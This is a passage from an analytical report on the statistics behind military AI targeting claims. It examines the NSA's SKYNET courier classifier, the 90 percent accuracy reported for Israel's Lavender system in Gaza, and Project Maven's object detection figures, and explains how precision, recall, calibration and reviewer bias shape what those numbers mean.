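Reviewers usually examine only the people a program has flagged, which at best lets them measure precision. They can't measure recall without knowing how many fighters the program missed. Suppose 900 of 1,000 flagged people are fighters. Recall is 90 percent if the program missed 100 other fighters and about 9 percent if it missed 9,000, but the files on the flagged people would be the same in both cases.

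Checking a random sample of unflagged people would fill the gap, but the sample would have to be large. In the invented territory of a million people described earlier, the classifier missed 3,000 fighters, who were among the 924,500 unflagged residents. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about three fighters, too few for a good estimate, and the army would have to investigate hundreds of civilians to find them.

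An army that checks only the people it has attacked can also misjudge precision. Suppose a system flags 1,000 people, and the army strikes the 200 with the strongest evidence against them. Of those 200, 180 turn out to be fighters, but only half of the other 800 are. The army would measure a precision of 90 percent, when precision across the whole list is 58 percent.

Doctors face a similar problem, called verification bias, when only some patients have the definitive test, perhaps because it involves surgery. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, found 51 statistical methods for studies with unverified patients. The simpler ones assume that the reasons for verifying some patients and not others were recorded. A hospital may meet that condition if it sends everyone with a high score for a biopsy. An army is less likely to, because its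 decision to strike one man and not another may depend on unrecorded factors such as an informant's tip, cloud cover or a commander's hunch.

### Learning from a few known cases

Developers normally train a classifier on labelled examples of both categories, in this case fighters and non-fighters. An army may have a list of people it is confident are fighters but no equivalent list of non-fighters. Developers can then use positive-unlabelled learning, which trains the classifier on the known fighters and on everyone else, who are left unlabelled. Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool with the same underlying technology, was trained this way.

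The simplest version of the method assumes that the known fighters are typical of all fighters. Suppose the army knows one fighter in ten, and every fighter was equally likely to become known. If 4 percent of people with a certain pattern of phone use are on its list, then

share who are fighters = 0.04 / 0.10 = 40%.

Now suppose the army mostly knows commanders, who make a lot of calls. It knows 40 percent of the fighters among heavy callers, so if 4 percent of heavy callers are on the list, 10 percent are fighters. It knows only 1 percent of the fighters among people who seldom call, so if 0.5 percent of those people are on the list, half are fighters. Dividing by 0.10 gives 40 percent for the heavy callers and 5 percent for the others. The program will overestimate the chance that civilians who call a lot are fighters, and it will miss fighters who seldom call. Testing it on other names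 from the same list won't reveal the problem, because those names are mostly commanders too.

### SKYNET

In June 2012, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) presented a program that tried to find couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders from phone records in Pakistan. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces the leaked slides. The program used 80 measures of how each phone moved and communicated to look for phones that behaved like those of known couriers. It had seven known couriers and a search population of 55 million.

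Each of the seven known cases was a pairing of a phone number with a SIM card, so there may have been fewer than seven people. The analysts trained the program on six pairs, tested whether it could find the seventh, and repeated this for each pair. For comparison, they used 100,000 randomly chosen phones, which they assumed did not belong to targets. Their best classifier was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data. When the threshold was set to miss half of the couriers, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of the random phones.

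The analysts then added training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the mobile numbers that had "interesting" travel patterns. The false alarm rate fell to 0.008 percent, again with half of the couriers missed. But a number in a report that mentions couriers may not belong to a courier, and choosing examples by their travel patterns assumes some of what the program was supposed to discover.

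Both rates are low, but they apply to a huge population. Nobody knows how many of the phones belonged to couriers, so the last column of the table assumes 1,000, of which the program finds half.

| False alarm rate | Flagged among 100,000 random phones | False alarms among 55 million | Precision with 1,000 couriers' phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 180 | 99,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.008% | 8 | 4,400 | 10% |

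In *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, Grothoff and Porup (2016) estimated 15,000 false alarms by applying the lower rate to Pakistan's whole population instead of the 55 million phones that the NSA scanned.

The error rates are also uncertain. The test included only seven couriers, so a threshold that missed about half of them could find anywhere from 18 to 82 percent of all couriers, even if the seven were a random sample. The 0.008 percent false-alarm rate is based on about eight phones in a random sample of 100,000. One of those eight could have belonged to a real courier, because if the country had 1,000 couriers' phones, a sample that size would include about two.

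Patrick Ball, a data scientist who has testified before war crimes tribunals, told Grothoff and Porup that the results would be worthless if the NSA had tested the program on the records it was trained on. The slides show that the analysts held out each known pair in turn, which partly answers this objection. It is unclear whether they also tested on new random phones, and if they did not, the false alarm rates are understated. Ball's other objection, that a program trained on so few people will overlook terrorists who behave differently from them, is harder to answer. A courier for al-Qaeda's leaders may live very differently from a bomb-maker or a local commander.

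George Danezis, a computer scientist at University College London, pointed out that precision would be higher if the NSA applied the program only to people already close to suspects. Suppose there are 100 couriers among 10,000 such people. At a false alarm rate of 0.18 percent, the program would flag 50 of the couriers and about 18 other people, for a precision of 74 percent. But friends and relatives of suspects probably resemble couriers more than random Pakistanis do. If the false alarm rate in this group were ten times higher, precision would fall to 22 percent.

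When the analysts ran the program on all 55 million phones, 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under surveillance. Chance would have produced fewer than one. The analysts concluded that they were on the right track, and the program evidently found people who interested the NSA. But people are put under surveillance because they are suspected, and the result doesn't show whether the other 479 phones belonged to couriers.

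The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide called him a member of al-Qaeda and gave his terrorism watch list number. The Intercept (2015) reported that Zaidan "absolutely" denied membership and that the presentation contained no evidence for it. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden and received his taped messages, so his travel and calls may well have resembled a courier's. Whether flagging him was a success or an error depends on whether the program was looking for al-Qaeda's contacts or its members. The NSA's analysts relied on the disputed label when they presented him as an example of what the program could do.

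Grothoff and Porup suggest that SKYNET may have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people, but the evidence for that is weak. They concede that nobody outside the government knows what happened to the people it flagged. The analysts called their results preliminary, and the NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used them. Drones had killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people in Pakistan since 2004, so the United States cannot have attacked everyone on a list of 99,000. A courier can also be more useful alive, because he may lead to the people he serves, as one did to bin Laden. A second presentation published by The Intercept shows the courier model as one of several analytic tools, and "analytic triage" as a separate stage. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* calls it unlikely that SKYNET selected targets alone, and more likely that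 analysts combined such results with other intelligence. Even then, SKYNET's errors could have affected the analysts' decisions.

### Scores that look like probabilities

An operator's screen may display a classifier's score as "90 percent confidence". The score is a measured frequency only if someone has checked the cases with that score and found about 90 percent of them correct. In a random forest, it may mean only that 90 percent of the trees voted yes. If 600 of 1,000 people with a score of 0.9 are fighters, the score ranks them above people with lower scores but overstates the chance that they are fighters.

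Comparing scores with results in this way is called calibration, and it needs true labels. If reviewers who confirm 70 percent of wrong flags supply the labels, developers can adjust the scores to match the reviewers' verdicts perfectly. A score of 0.9 will then mean a 90 percent chance that a reviewer agrees with the flag.

A well-calibrated score can also become wrong when the base rate changes. Suppose developers test a program on equal numbers of fighters and civilians, and 90 percent of the people who score 0.9 are fighters. That score is nine times as common among fighters as among civilians. In a territory where 3 percent of people are fighters, there are 3 fighters for every 97 civilians, so the chance that someone with the same score is a fighter is

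(9 × 3) / (9 × 3 + 97) ≈ 22%.

The program and the score are unchanged, but an operator who reads 0.9 as a probability will overestimate it about fourfold.

### What statistics can repair

The most direct remedy is to estimate s and f and correct the measured figure. To do that, an army needs enough flagged cases whose true answer it knows from better evidence, such as people it later captured and reliably identified. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, narrowing the range for the corrected figure to less than 10 points takes about 200 such cases, however many cases the imperfect judge scores.

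The reviewers must also make errors at the same rates on the known cases as on the rest. This condition seldom holds in war, because the cases that can later be settled tend to be the easier ones. A man captured in uniform with his membership papers was probably easy to classify beforehand. If reviewers rarely confirm a wrong flag in such cases but often do in obscure ones, the corrected accuracy figure will still be too high.

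Borrowed error rates can even reverse a comparison between two systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used language models to judge two other models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, s − f was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Fiedler found that using the same error rates for both models could make the better one appear worse, with misleadingly high confidence.

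An army replacing its targeting software could make the same mistake. Suppose the old program has a precision of 80 percent, and the new one has 60 percent but writes more persuasive summaries. Reviewers confirm every correct flag from either program, along with 50 percent of the old program's wrong flags and 80 percent of the new one's. They therefore agree with 90 percent of the old program's flags and 92 percent of the new one's. If the army measured the rate at which reviewers confirm wrong flags only for the old program and applies it to both, the corrected precision is 80 percent for the old program and 84 percent for the new, so the worse program still appears more precise.

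Another remedy is to use several reviewers. If each confirms 90 percent of correct flags and 30 percent of wrong ones, and their errors are independent, a majority of three would confirm 97 percent of correct flags and 22 percent of wrong ones. If all three read the same misleading file and reach the same conclusion, the majority still confirms 30 percent of wrong flags.

Latent class models estimate the reviewers' error rates without any known answers. Three reviewers who each answer yes or no can produce eight patterns of answers. The shares of these patterns add up to 100 percent, so only seven of them are independent. This matches the number of unknowns, which are s and f for each reviewer and the true precision. With two reviewers, there are only three independent shares and five unknowns, so the unknowns can't be solved for.

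This calculation depends on the three reviewers making independent errors. Military analysts often share intelligence feeds, training and superiors, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Statisticians can add terms for shared errors, but Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that models with different assumptions about those errors can fit the same data well and still give different answers. The reviewers must also be judging the same thing, as *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* notes for medical tests. If one reviewer applies the ICRC's definition of a fighter and another the Pentagon's, some of their disagreements will be about law, but the model will count them as mistakes.

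Panels of experts have the same problem. Withholding the program's score from panel members at least keeps them from counting its output as evidence. Medical researchers leave the test out of the reference standard for this reason. They also advise against rechecking only the disagreements. Suppose reviewers confirm 850 of 1,000 flags, and a second team re-examines the other 150 and agrees with the program in 50 cases. The reported figure rises from 85 to 90 percent. The recheck could not have lowered it, because the second team did not re-examine the 850 confirmed flags.

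The remaining remedy is to report a range instead of a single figure, as GAO did for the F-117's hit rate. Suppose investigators examine 400 flagged people and establish that 270 were fighters and 30 were not, but cannot resolve the other 100. Leaving out the unresolved cases gives a precision of 90 percent. Including them gives 67.5 percent if none were fighters and 92.5 percent if all were. The true precision falls within this range as long as the 300 resolved labels are right.

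If those labels are doubtful too, investigators can set limits on s and f instead. With an agreement of 90 percent, precision is between 86 and 95 percent if s is at least 0.95 and f is at most 0.3. If s could be as low as 0.9 and f as high as 0.7, the range is 67 to 100 percent. This method suits war best because it requires only defensible limits on the reviewers' errors. Without independent evidence about those errors, however, the justifiable range may be too wide to distinguish a good targeting system from a bad one.

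## What did the reported 90 percent accuracy of Lavender measure?

The 90 percent accuracy reported for Lavender is how often Israeli intelligence staff agreed, in a sample of people it had flagged, that the person was affiliated with Hamas. The figure comes from Abraham (2024), *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to produce targets in Gaza spoke to Abraham anonymously. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully check such claims unless the Israeli military opens its systems to them.

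### The officers' account and the military's

According to the officers, Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The army had trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it searched for people who resembled them. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine. The book's examples of suspicious signs include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

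In the interview *"Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system"* (2026), Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist who co-wrote a 2026 study of Lavender, describes the system's score as a statistical likeness to a few confirmed cases. That score is unrelated to the 90 percent accuracy figure.

Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. The list peaked at about 37,000 names, most of them supposedly junior militants. In earlier wars, the army had bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after a lengthy investigation of each one. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target, and investigating tens of thousands of people this way was impractical. About two weeks into the war, it allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds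 on each name, just to make sure the target was a man.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a statement last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) describe Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups. They say that being listed in it is not enough to make someone a target. By their account, an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander then decides whether to strike. In a separate reply to the Guardian, the IDF deny using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. Neither statement gives an accuracy figure.

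That denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. In a recording that Abraham obtained, the officer describes a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, ranks them and applies a threshold. The officer also said that humans made the final decisions. The lecture shows that the army had such a tool before the war, but it doesn't show how officers used Lavender during the war. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

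The significance of the 90 percent figure depends on which account is right. If analysts investigated every name, they would have caught some of Lavender's mistakes, and the approved targets could have been more than 90 percent correct. If officers checked only the target's sex, almost every man Lavender wrongly flagged would have stayed on the list.

### A sample of several hundred names

Before the army approved the lists, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had flagged. They found that Lavender was 90 percent accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. Because the sample included only flagged people, the figure measures precision, the share of flagged people whom the staff judged to be affiliated with Hamas.

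With a random sample of that size, chance would have shifted the result by only about 3 percentage points either way, but mistakes by the analysts could have shifted it far more.

The army has not published the exact sample size, the threshold, the evidence the analysts saw or their criteria for affiliation. Abraham's article uses the 90 percent figure for affiliation with Hamas in one passage, but elsewhere describes the remaining 10 percent as people who were not members of Hamas's military wing. Affiliation with Hamas is broader than membership in its military wing, because Hamas also governed Gaza and its ministries employed police officers and civil defence workers.

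Suppose that of 400 people in the sample, 300 belonged to the armed wing, 60 were police officers or civil defence workers, and 40 had no connection to Hamas. Lavender would be 90 percent precise at finding people affiliated with Hamas but only 75 percent precise at finding members of its armed wing. Its precision at finding people whom the law allows an army to attack could differ from both figures, depending on the legal test. If the analysts counted only members of the armed wing as correct, this problem disappears, but nobody outside the army can tell whether they did.

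What the analysts could have compared Lavender's classifications with is also unclear. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said the army did not know who the junior militants were because it had not routinely tracked them before the war. Analysts could check a brigade commander against a file their colleagues had built up over years, but for a junior man whom Lavender had just flagged, they may have had little besides the calls, contacts and movements that had raised his score. Captured membership lists or informants could have supplied independent evidence, but the army has not said whether the analysts used any.

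The sample contained only people Lavender had flagged, so the analysts probably also knew how it had classified each person, even if they could not see the scores. The army could have avoided this by mixing in some unflagged residents without telling the analysts which were which.

Lavender's recall can't be calculated from the sample and can only be guessed at using a figure from another source. The army's later intelligence database listed 47,653 members of the two armed wings. If that was the true number, and 90 percent of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list were among them, Lavender would have found 33,300 members and missed about 14,400, for a recall of about 70 percent.

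On the same assumptions, Lavender wrongly flagged 3,700 of about 2.25 million other residents, or one in 600. This false alarm rate would be close to the one the NSA first reported for SKYNET, and Lavender's recall would be higher. Lavender would have classified 99.2 percent of all residents correctly. These figures all depend on a membership total that the army compiled for another purpose, whereas the 90 percent comes from a reported check.

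### Why later lists could be worse

The officers told Abraham that the army kept changing the threshold. B. said that they were under constant pressure to supply more targets, and that on days when nobody scored high enough, they attacked people with lower scores. Even if the 90 percent figure was right for the list the analysts sampled, it may not have been right for the people added afterwards.

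In an invented example, 20,000 people score at least 80, and 18,000 of them are fighters, for a precision of 90 percent. Lowering the threshold to 70 adds 17,000 people, of whom 10,200 are fighters. The precision of the whole list falls to 76 percent. But an officer who lowers the threshold because he has run out of targets will attack only the added people, of whom 60 percent are fighters.

B. also said the army sometimes defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and Lavender then flagged police officers and civil defence workers. Another source, who had worked with the army's data scientists, said the data scientists had trained Lavender on some employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, including civil defence workers. He objected that this made Lavender more likely to select other civilians who used their phones in similar ways. A civil defence worker may call many colleagues during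 an airstrike and travel to the site, as a medic or a volunteer might. If the analysts who checked the sample used the same broad definition, they would have counted some of these flags as correct.

B. attributed most of Lavender's mistakes to phones that had passed to someone else. A militant might have given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, and the army then bombed that person at home with his family. Another officer said that Palestinians changed phones all the time during the war. Many more people fled their homes after the analysts checked their sample, so a phone that the analysts had matched to the right man in October could have belonged to his cousin by December.

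The check on the target's sex caught some of these errors. The army assumed that the armed wings had no women, so a woman's voice on the line meant that Lavender had probably made a mistake. If 15 of the 40 wrongly flagged people in a sample of 400 were women, removing them would raise precision from 90 to 93.5 percent. The check could not catch men who were wrongly flagged, such as a brother who had inherited the phone.

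The number of women whom officers rejected would help estimate how many errors remained, but the army has not published it. If militants' phones passed to men as often as to women, each rejected woman would suggest that roughly one wrongly flagged man was still on the list.

### Finding the target at home

Officers entered names from Lavender into tracking programs such as "Where's Daddy?", which alerted them when a target came home. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. This second step could make the list less accurate, because men who are not fighters may be easier to find at home.

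Suppose a list of 1,000 men contains 900 fighters and 100 civilians. On a given night, 80 percent of the civilians sleep at home, but only 20 percent of the fighters do, since the others are in tunnels or with their units. The tracking program finds 180 fighters and 80 civilians at home. The list is 90 percent correct, but only 69 percent of the men the army could bomb that night are fighters. The actual proportions are unknown, and the gap would be smaller if most fighters regularly went home.

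A target could also leave before the bomb fell. Three officers described an incident in which the army bombed a family's home and later learned that the intended target was not inside. Another source said that the army knew a man was home at 8 p.m. but did not bomb the building until 3 a.m. By then, he had moved his family to another house, and two other families with children were in the building. If, for example, 90 of every 100 targets are fighters but a fifth of those fighters have left by the time of the strike, at most 72 of the 100 strikes can kill the intended fighter.

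In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence listened to relatives' phone calls after such a strike to find out whether the target had died and how many civilians had died with him. The officers said that the army dropped this form of battle damage assessment for junior militants marked by AI to save time. The air force reported whether the building had been destroyed, and the officers moved on to the next target. In those reports, a strike would have looked like a success even if the target had survived or had been wrongly flagged. The army therefore lost its best chance to check whether the 90 percent figure still held.

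The IDF told the Guardian that commanders judge whether a strike is proportionate from the information they have beforehand, not from its results. That is the right legal test for an individual decision, but an army that does not examine the results of its strikes cannot learn how often its information is wrong.

### Fighters targeted and civilians killed

Even strikes based on a perfect target list can kill mostly civilians, because they also kill bystanders. Suppose an army bombs 100 homes, each to kill one target, and 90 of the targets are fighters. If every strike kills its target and five civilian bystanders, the strikes kill 600 people, of whom 90, or 15 percent, are fighters. The other 510 are the 10 wrongly chosen targets and 500 bystanders.

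If p is the precision of the target list and k is the number of bystanders killed in each strike, then

civilian share of the dead = 1 − p / (1 + k).

| Precision of the target list | No bystanders killed | 1 per strike | 5 per strike | 15 per strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 83% | 94% |
| 90% | 10% | 55% | 85% | 94% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 92% | 97% |

If each strike killed its target and five civilian bystanders, 83 percent of the dead would be civilians even if every target on the list were a fighter. That matches +972 Magazine's estimate for all deaths in Gaza up to May 2025. The share would also be 83 percent if only 17 percent of the targets were fighters and the strikes killed no bystanders. The 83 percent estimate therefore neither supports nor refutes the reported 90 percent accuracy.

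Precision still matters to the people the software might wrongly flag, and it matters more than the civilian share of deaths suggests. If each strike kills five bystanders, raising precision from 50 to 100 percent lowers the civilian share only from 92 to 83 percent, but it cuts civilian deaths per fighter killed from 11 to 5.

The number of bystanders killed depended on limits set by the army, not by Lavender. Two officers said that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. It had previously authorised no civilian deaths in attacks on low-ranking militants. B. said the limit started at 15, dropped to five and later rose again. When it was five, officers struggled to attack because they could not bomb a house if the whole family was at home. For some senior commanders, the army accepted more than 100 civilian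 deaths. Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the air campaign against Islamic State, said his side's limit for a low-level commander was typically zero.

The IDF denies setting such limits by category and says it weighs the military advantage of each strike against the expected civilian harm. The reported limits are maximums, so multiplying 15 or 20 by the number of strikes would overstate the toll if most houses held fewer people. But officers applied the limits to estimates of how many people were inside, which could be far too low.

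Three officers said that the army used only unguided bombs against junior militants, to save more expensive ones, and that the unguided bombs usually destroyed the whole house. The army therefore avoided junior targets in high-rise buildings, where it would have needed a costlier bomb that could hit a single floor. The military told the Guardian that most of its munitions were guided and that aircraft could drop unguided ones precisely. Both accounts could be true, because an unguided bomb that hits a house precisely still kills the family inside.

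Testimony published in 2026 emphasizes these decisions more than mistaken identity. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) present the killing of civilians in Gaza as calculated and intentional. The article introduces their documentary of the same name, which takes its title from the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The film features 24 Israeli military and intelligence insiders, according to Sight and Sound's *NAZA*. If officers expected a family to die and approved the strike anyway, those deaths would not count as errors in any measure of Lavender's accuracy.

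### Did the errors kill 3,700 people?

The 10 percent error rate reported for Lavender measured how often analysts judged its identifications to be wrong. Multiplying it by 37,000 gives 3,700, but that is not a count of people killed by Lavender's mistakes. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) described the 10 percent as an error rate in targeting, which it explained as bombing the wrong person. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on AI and authoritarianism, comes closer with "identification error margin", but leaves out that the analysts' own judgement was the standard.

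The number of people wrongly killed would be 3,700 only if the precision found in the sample held for the longest list and the army killed everyone on it. The army did not kill that many people in the first six weeks, when the Gaza Health Ministry counted about 15,000 deaths altogether, including many women and children. It does not appear to have done so later either. If the army had killed all 37,000 people on the list and 90 percent of them had been fighters, it would have killed 33,300 fighters. Its own database recorded 8,900 dead by May 2025, from every kind of attack.

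The officers disagreed about how many people on the list the army attacked. B. spoke of thousands. Another officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. A third said that the army started by putting several thousand people into the tracking systems and, within a few weeks, had added everyone Lavender marked, tens of thousands in all. These accounts may be partly compatible, since the army did not necessarily attack everyone it tracked, but they do not establish how many strikes there were.

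The 3,700 figure also leaves out people who died alongside a wrongly chosen target. Suppose the army attacked 1,000 people from the list, and each strike killed the target and five others. At a precision of 90 percent, 100 of those strikes would have hit wrongly chosen targets, killing 600 people. At 70 percent, mistaken strikes would have killed 1,800. The number of people killed because of Lavender's errors could therefore be well below 3,700 or above it. The 90 percent figure supports only the claim that, if that precision held for the longest list, about 3,700 people on it were not affiliated with Hamas.

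### The case for a statistical standard

Some officers defended their reliance on Lavender. B. said everyone there, including him, had lost people on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. Another officer argued that investigating each junior militant would take too much time in a war, so the army had to accept some mistakes. *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza* (Neustein, 2026) similarly presents Lavender as an inevitable part of the conflict.

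B.'s argument is partly persuasive. Angry or frightened soldiers do misidentify people. The Rafah battalion, for example, recorded about 100 dead "terrorists", nearly all of them reportedly unarmed. A program applies the same rule to everyone, and analysts can test that rule on a sample. But nobody has published an error rate for Israeli soldiers or analysts choosing from the same population, so there is no evidence that Lavender did better. A more relevant comparison is with the trained analysts who investigated each target before the war, who were not choosing targets in the middle of a battle.

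Lavender did not remove emotion from the process either. People still chose the threshold, the definition of a militant and the number of civilians they were willing to kill. B. himself described superiors shouting for more targets. Another officer, D., thought the policy on civilian deaths was so permissive that it had an element of revenge. Consistent scoring will not restrain officers who lower the threshold when they run short of targets.

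An average error rate also doesn't show how the risk of error differs between individuals. Suppose that ten of 100 flagged men were flagged by mistake, and that a phone call to check who is using each phone would reveal eight of those mistakes. An officer who skips the call because the list is "statistically fine" accepts errors he could easily have prevented. Saving time matters if a militant is about to fire a rocket, but much less if he is asleep at home and the army is prepared to wait seven hours before bombing him.

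Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, objects more broadly that accuracy is not the same as restraint, because even if AI makes each strike more precise, it also makes many more strikes possible. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. Not all of these targets were people, and the government was demanding heavier bombing whether or not the army had approved targets, so the software cannot explain the whole increase.

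However, the arithmetic behind the objection is sound. An army that investigates 50 senior commanders and is wrong about 20 percent of them has ten wrong names on its list. If it instead flags 37,000 people and is wrong about 10 percent, it has 3,700 wrong names, even though the error rate is half as high.

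## What do accuracy figures for recognising vehicles and other objects show?

The identity of a tank parked on a test range is certain, unlike a suspect's membership of Hamas. Accuracy figures for objects can therefore be much more trustworthy than the figure for Lavender, if the testers explain what they photographed and how they counted.

Early US Army trials used targets of this kind. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 trial at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, in which a program scanned satellite images, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm it. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes a test there the same year in which an algorithm found an inflatable tank in the open and a Marine missile system struck it.

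Even an easy label like "tank" needs a rule for what counts. "Tank" was the right label for the inflatable tank in the exercise, but it would have been wrong in Kosovo, where Yugoslav forces set out dummies to draw NATO's bombs. Burnt-out tanks need a rule too, because an artillery officer wants the software to ignore them, while an analyst assessing damage wants it to find them and mark them as destroyed.

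### How testers score a detector

A detector has to find objects as well as name them. It draws boxes on an image and gives each box a label and a score. To test it, people draw their own boxes around every relevant object in images that the software has not seen before, and a program matches the two sets. The boxes rarely coincide exactly, so the program calculates

overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them.

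Many tests count a detection as correct if the label is right and the overlap is at least 0.5. In a satellite image where each pixel covers half a metre, a tank fills about 14 by 7 pixels. If the software's box is the right size but one pixel too far right and one too low, the overlap is 78/118, or 0.66, and the detection counts. The same error on an object of 4 by 4 pixels gives an overlap of 9/23, or 0.39. The test then records both a missed object and a false alarm, although the box would have led an operator to the right place.

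Recall and precision apply to object detectors as before, but accuracy in the strict sense does not, because nobody can count the empty places where a detector correctly drew no box. A detector described as "60 percent accurate" may have found 60 percent of the tanks, or 60 percent of the boxes it drew may have contained one. The figure may also come from an easier test, in which the detector only had to label pictures that were already cropped.

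For a detector that searches large areas, the number of false alarms per square kilometre can matter more than any percentage. Project Maven's software still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it reached Ukraine, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of a book about the programme. A detector that found 30 of the 50 tanks in an area of 100 square kilometres would have a recall of 60 percent. If it also labelled ten other things per square kilometre as tanks, it would make 1,000 false detections, and fewer than 3 percent of all its detections would be tanks.

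Video adds another choice, which is whether to count by frame or by object. Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who wrote the book, told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that Maven's first algorithms judged each frame separately, so their boxes flickered on and off and distracted the operators. A truck in view for ten seconds appears in about 300 frames. If the software finds it in 180 of them, recall is 60 percent counted by frame and 100 percent counted by truck.

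### Maven's first figures

Maven's first published figures came from a trial in late 2017, when its software labelled people, cars and types of building in video from a small drone. It was right about 60 percent of the time after a few days and about 80 percent just over a week into the trial, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). The team updated the algorithm six times in about eight days. The article does not explain how the percentages were calculated or whether missed objects counted. Analysts corrected the software's mistakes, so they probably also supplied the correct answers used to score it.

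Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said the new location had unfamiliar animals, more scrub or fewer buildings than the training videos. The updates adapted the software to that place. If the team measured the 80 percent on footage like that used for the updates, the figure would be a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

Manson's book, *Project Maven* (2026), gives a less flattering account of the early days. Special operations troops in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, according to Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. It later helped at times, once spotting a person in the bushes whom no analyst had seen, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. Government Executive placed its trial in the Middle East, so the two accounts may describe different deployments. Even if they describe the same one,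 they could both be right, because software can find most of the objects in view and still make many false detections. If 100 people and vehicles are in view and the software finds 80 of them but also draws 90 boxes around other things, its recall is 80 percent and its precision is 47 percent. The early algorithms did make false detections, such as labelling clouds as flying school buses.

The labels were unreliable too. Manson told The Wire China that the team first asked volunteers from the armed services to label the images. The volunteers were inconsistent, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the pictures. Commercial firms then took over, with mixed results.

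### The 60 and 84 percent figures

The best-known comparison between Maven and people comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report. Writers who repeated its figures differed on what they measured. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, described them as results for identifying a tank. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the same report, already refers to "objects". So does Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, a Military Times article that Air Force Times also carried.

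| Account | Task | Soldiers or analysts | Maven | Maven in harder conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| York | Identify a tank | 84% | Closer to 60% | 30% in snow |
| *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* | Identify objects | 84% | About 60% | Lower outside deserts |
| Livingstone | Identify objects "overall" | 84% | Roughly 60% | Below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility |

None of these accounts gives the number of images, the place, the source of the labels or the penalty for a false alarm. They also don't establish that the soldiers and the software saw the same pictures. York mentions only "various types of imaging data".

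An accuracy figure for tanks does not apply to other objects. The same software might recognise 90 percent of aircraft parked on a runway and 20 percent of mortars under trees, so its overall figure would depend on how many of each were in the test. It would also depend on the weather in the images. If a fifth of the test images showed snow, and Maven identified 30 percent of the tanks in those and 67.5 percent in the rest, its overall score would be 60 percent. In a month when four-fifths of the images showed snow, the same software would score 37.5 percent.

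People's 84 percent is well above the software's 60 percent, but Maven's developers considered such comparisons unfair. Manson told The Wire China that the developers had long lacked a human baseline, and that they argued algorithms could search far more territory than people could. The argument is sound within limits. Soldiers who recognise 84 percent of the tanks in the images they examine, but have time for only a fifth of the images, will find about 17 percent of all the tanks, while software that scans every image will find 60 percent. If the soldiers then check the software's boxes and again recognise 84 percent of the tanks, the combination finds about 50 percent, with many of the false alarms removed.

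### When the landscape changes

Maven's scores fell in unfamiliar terrain. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan succeeded only 30 percent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent in Ukraine, according to Manson's interview with The Wire China. The algorithms could not recognise objects in snow, and they were no use for battle damage assessment because they could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off.

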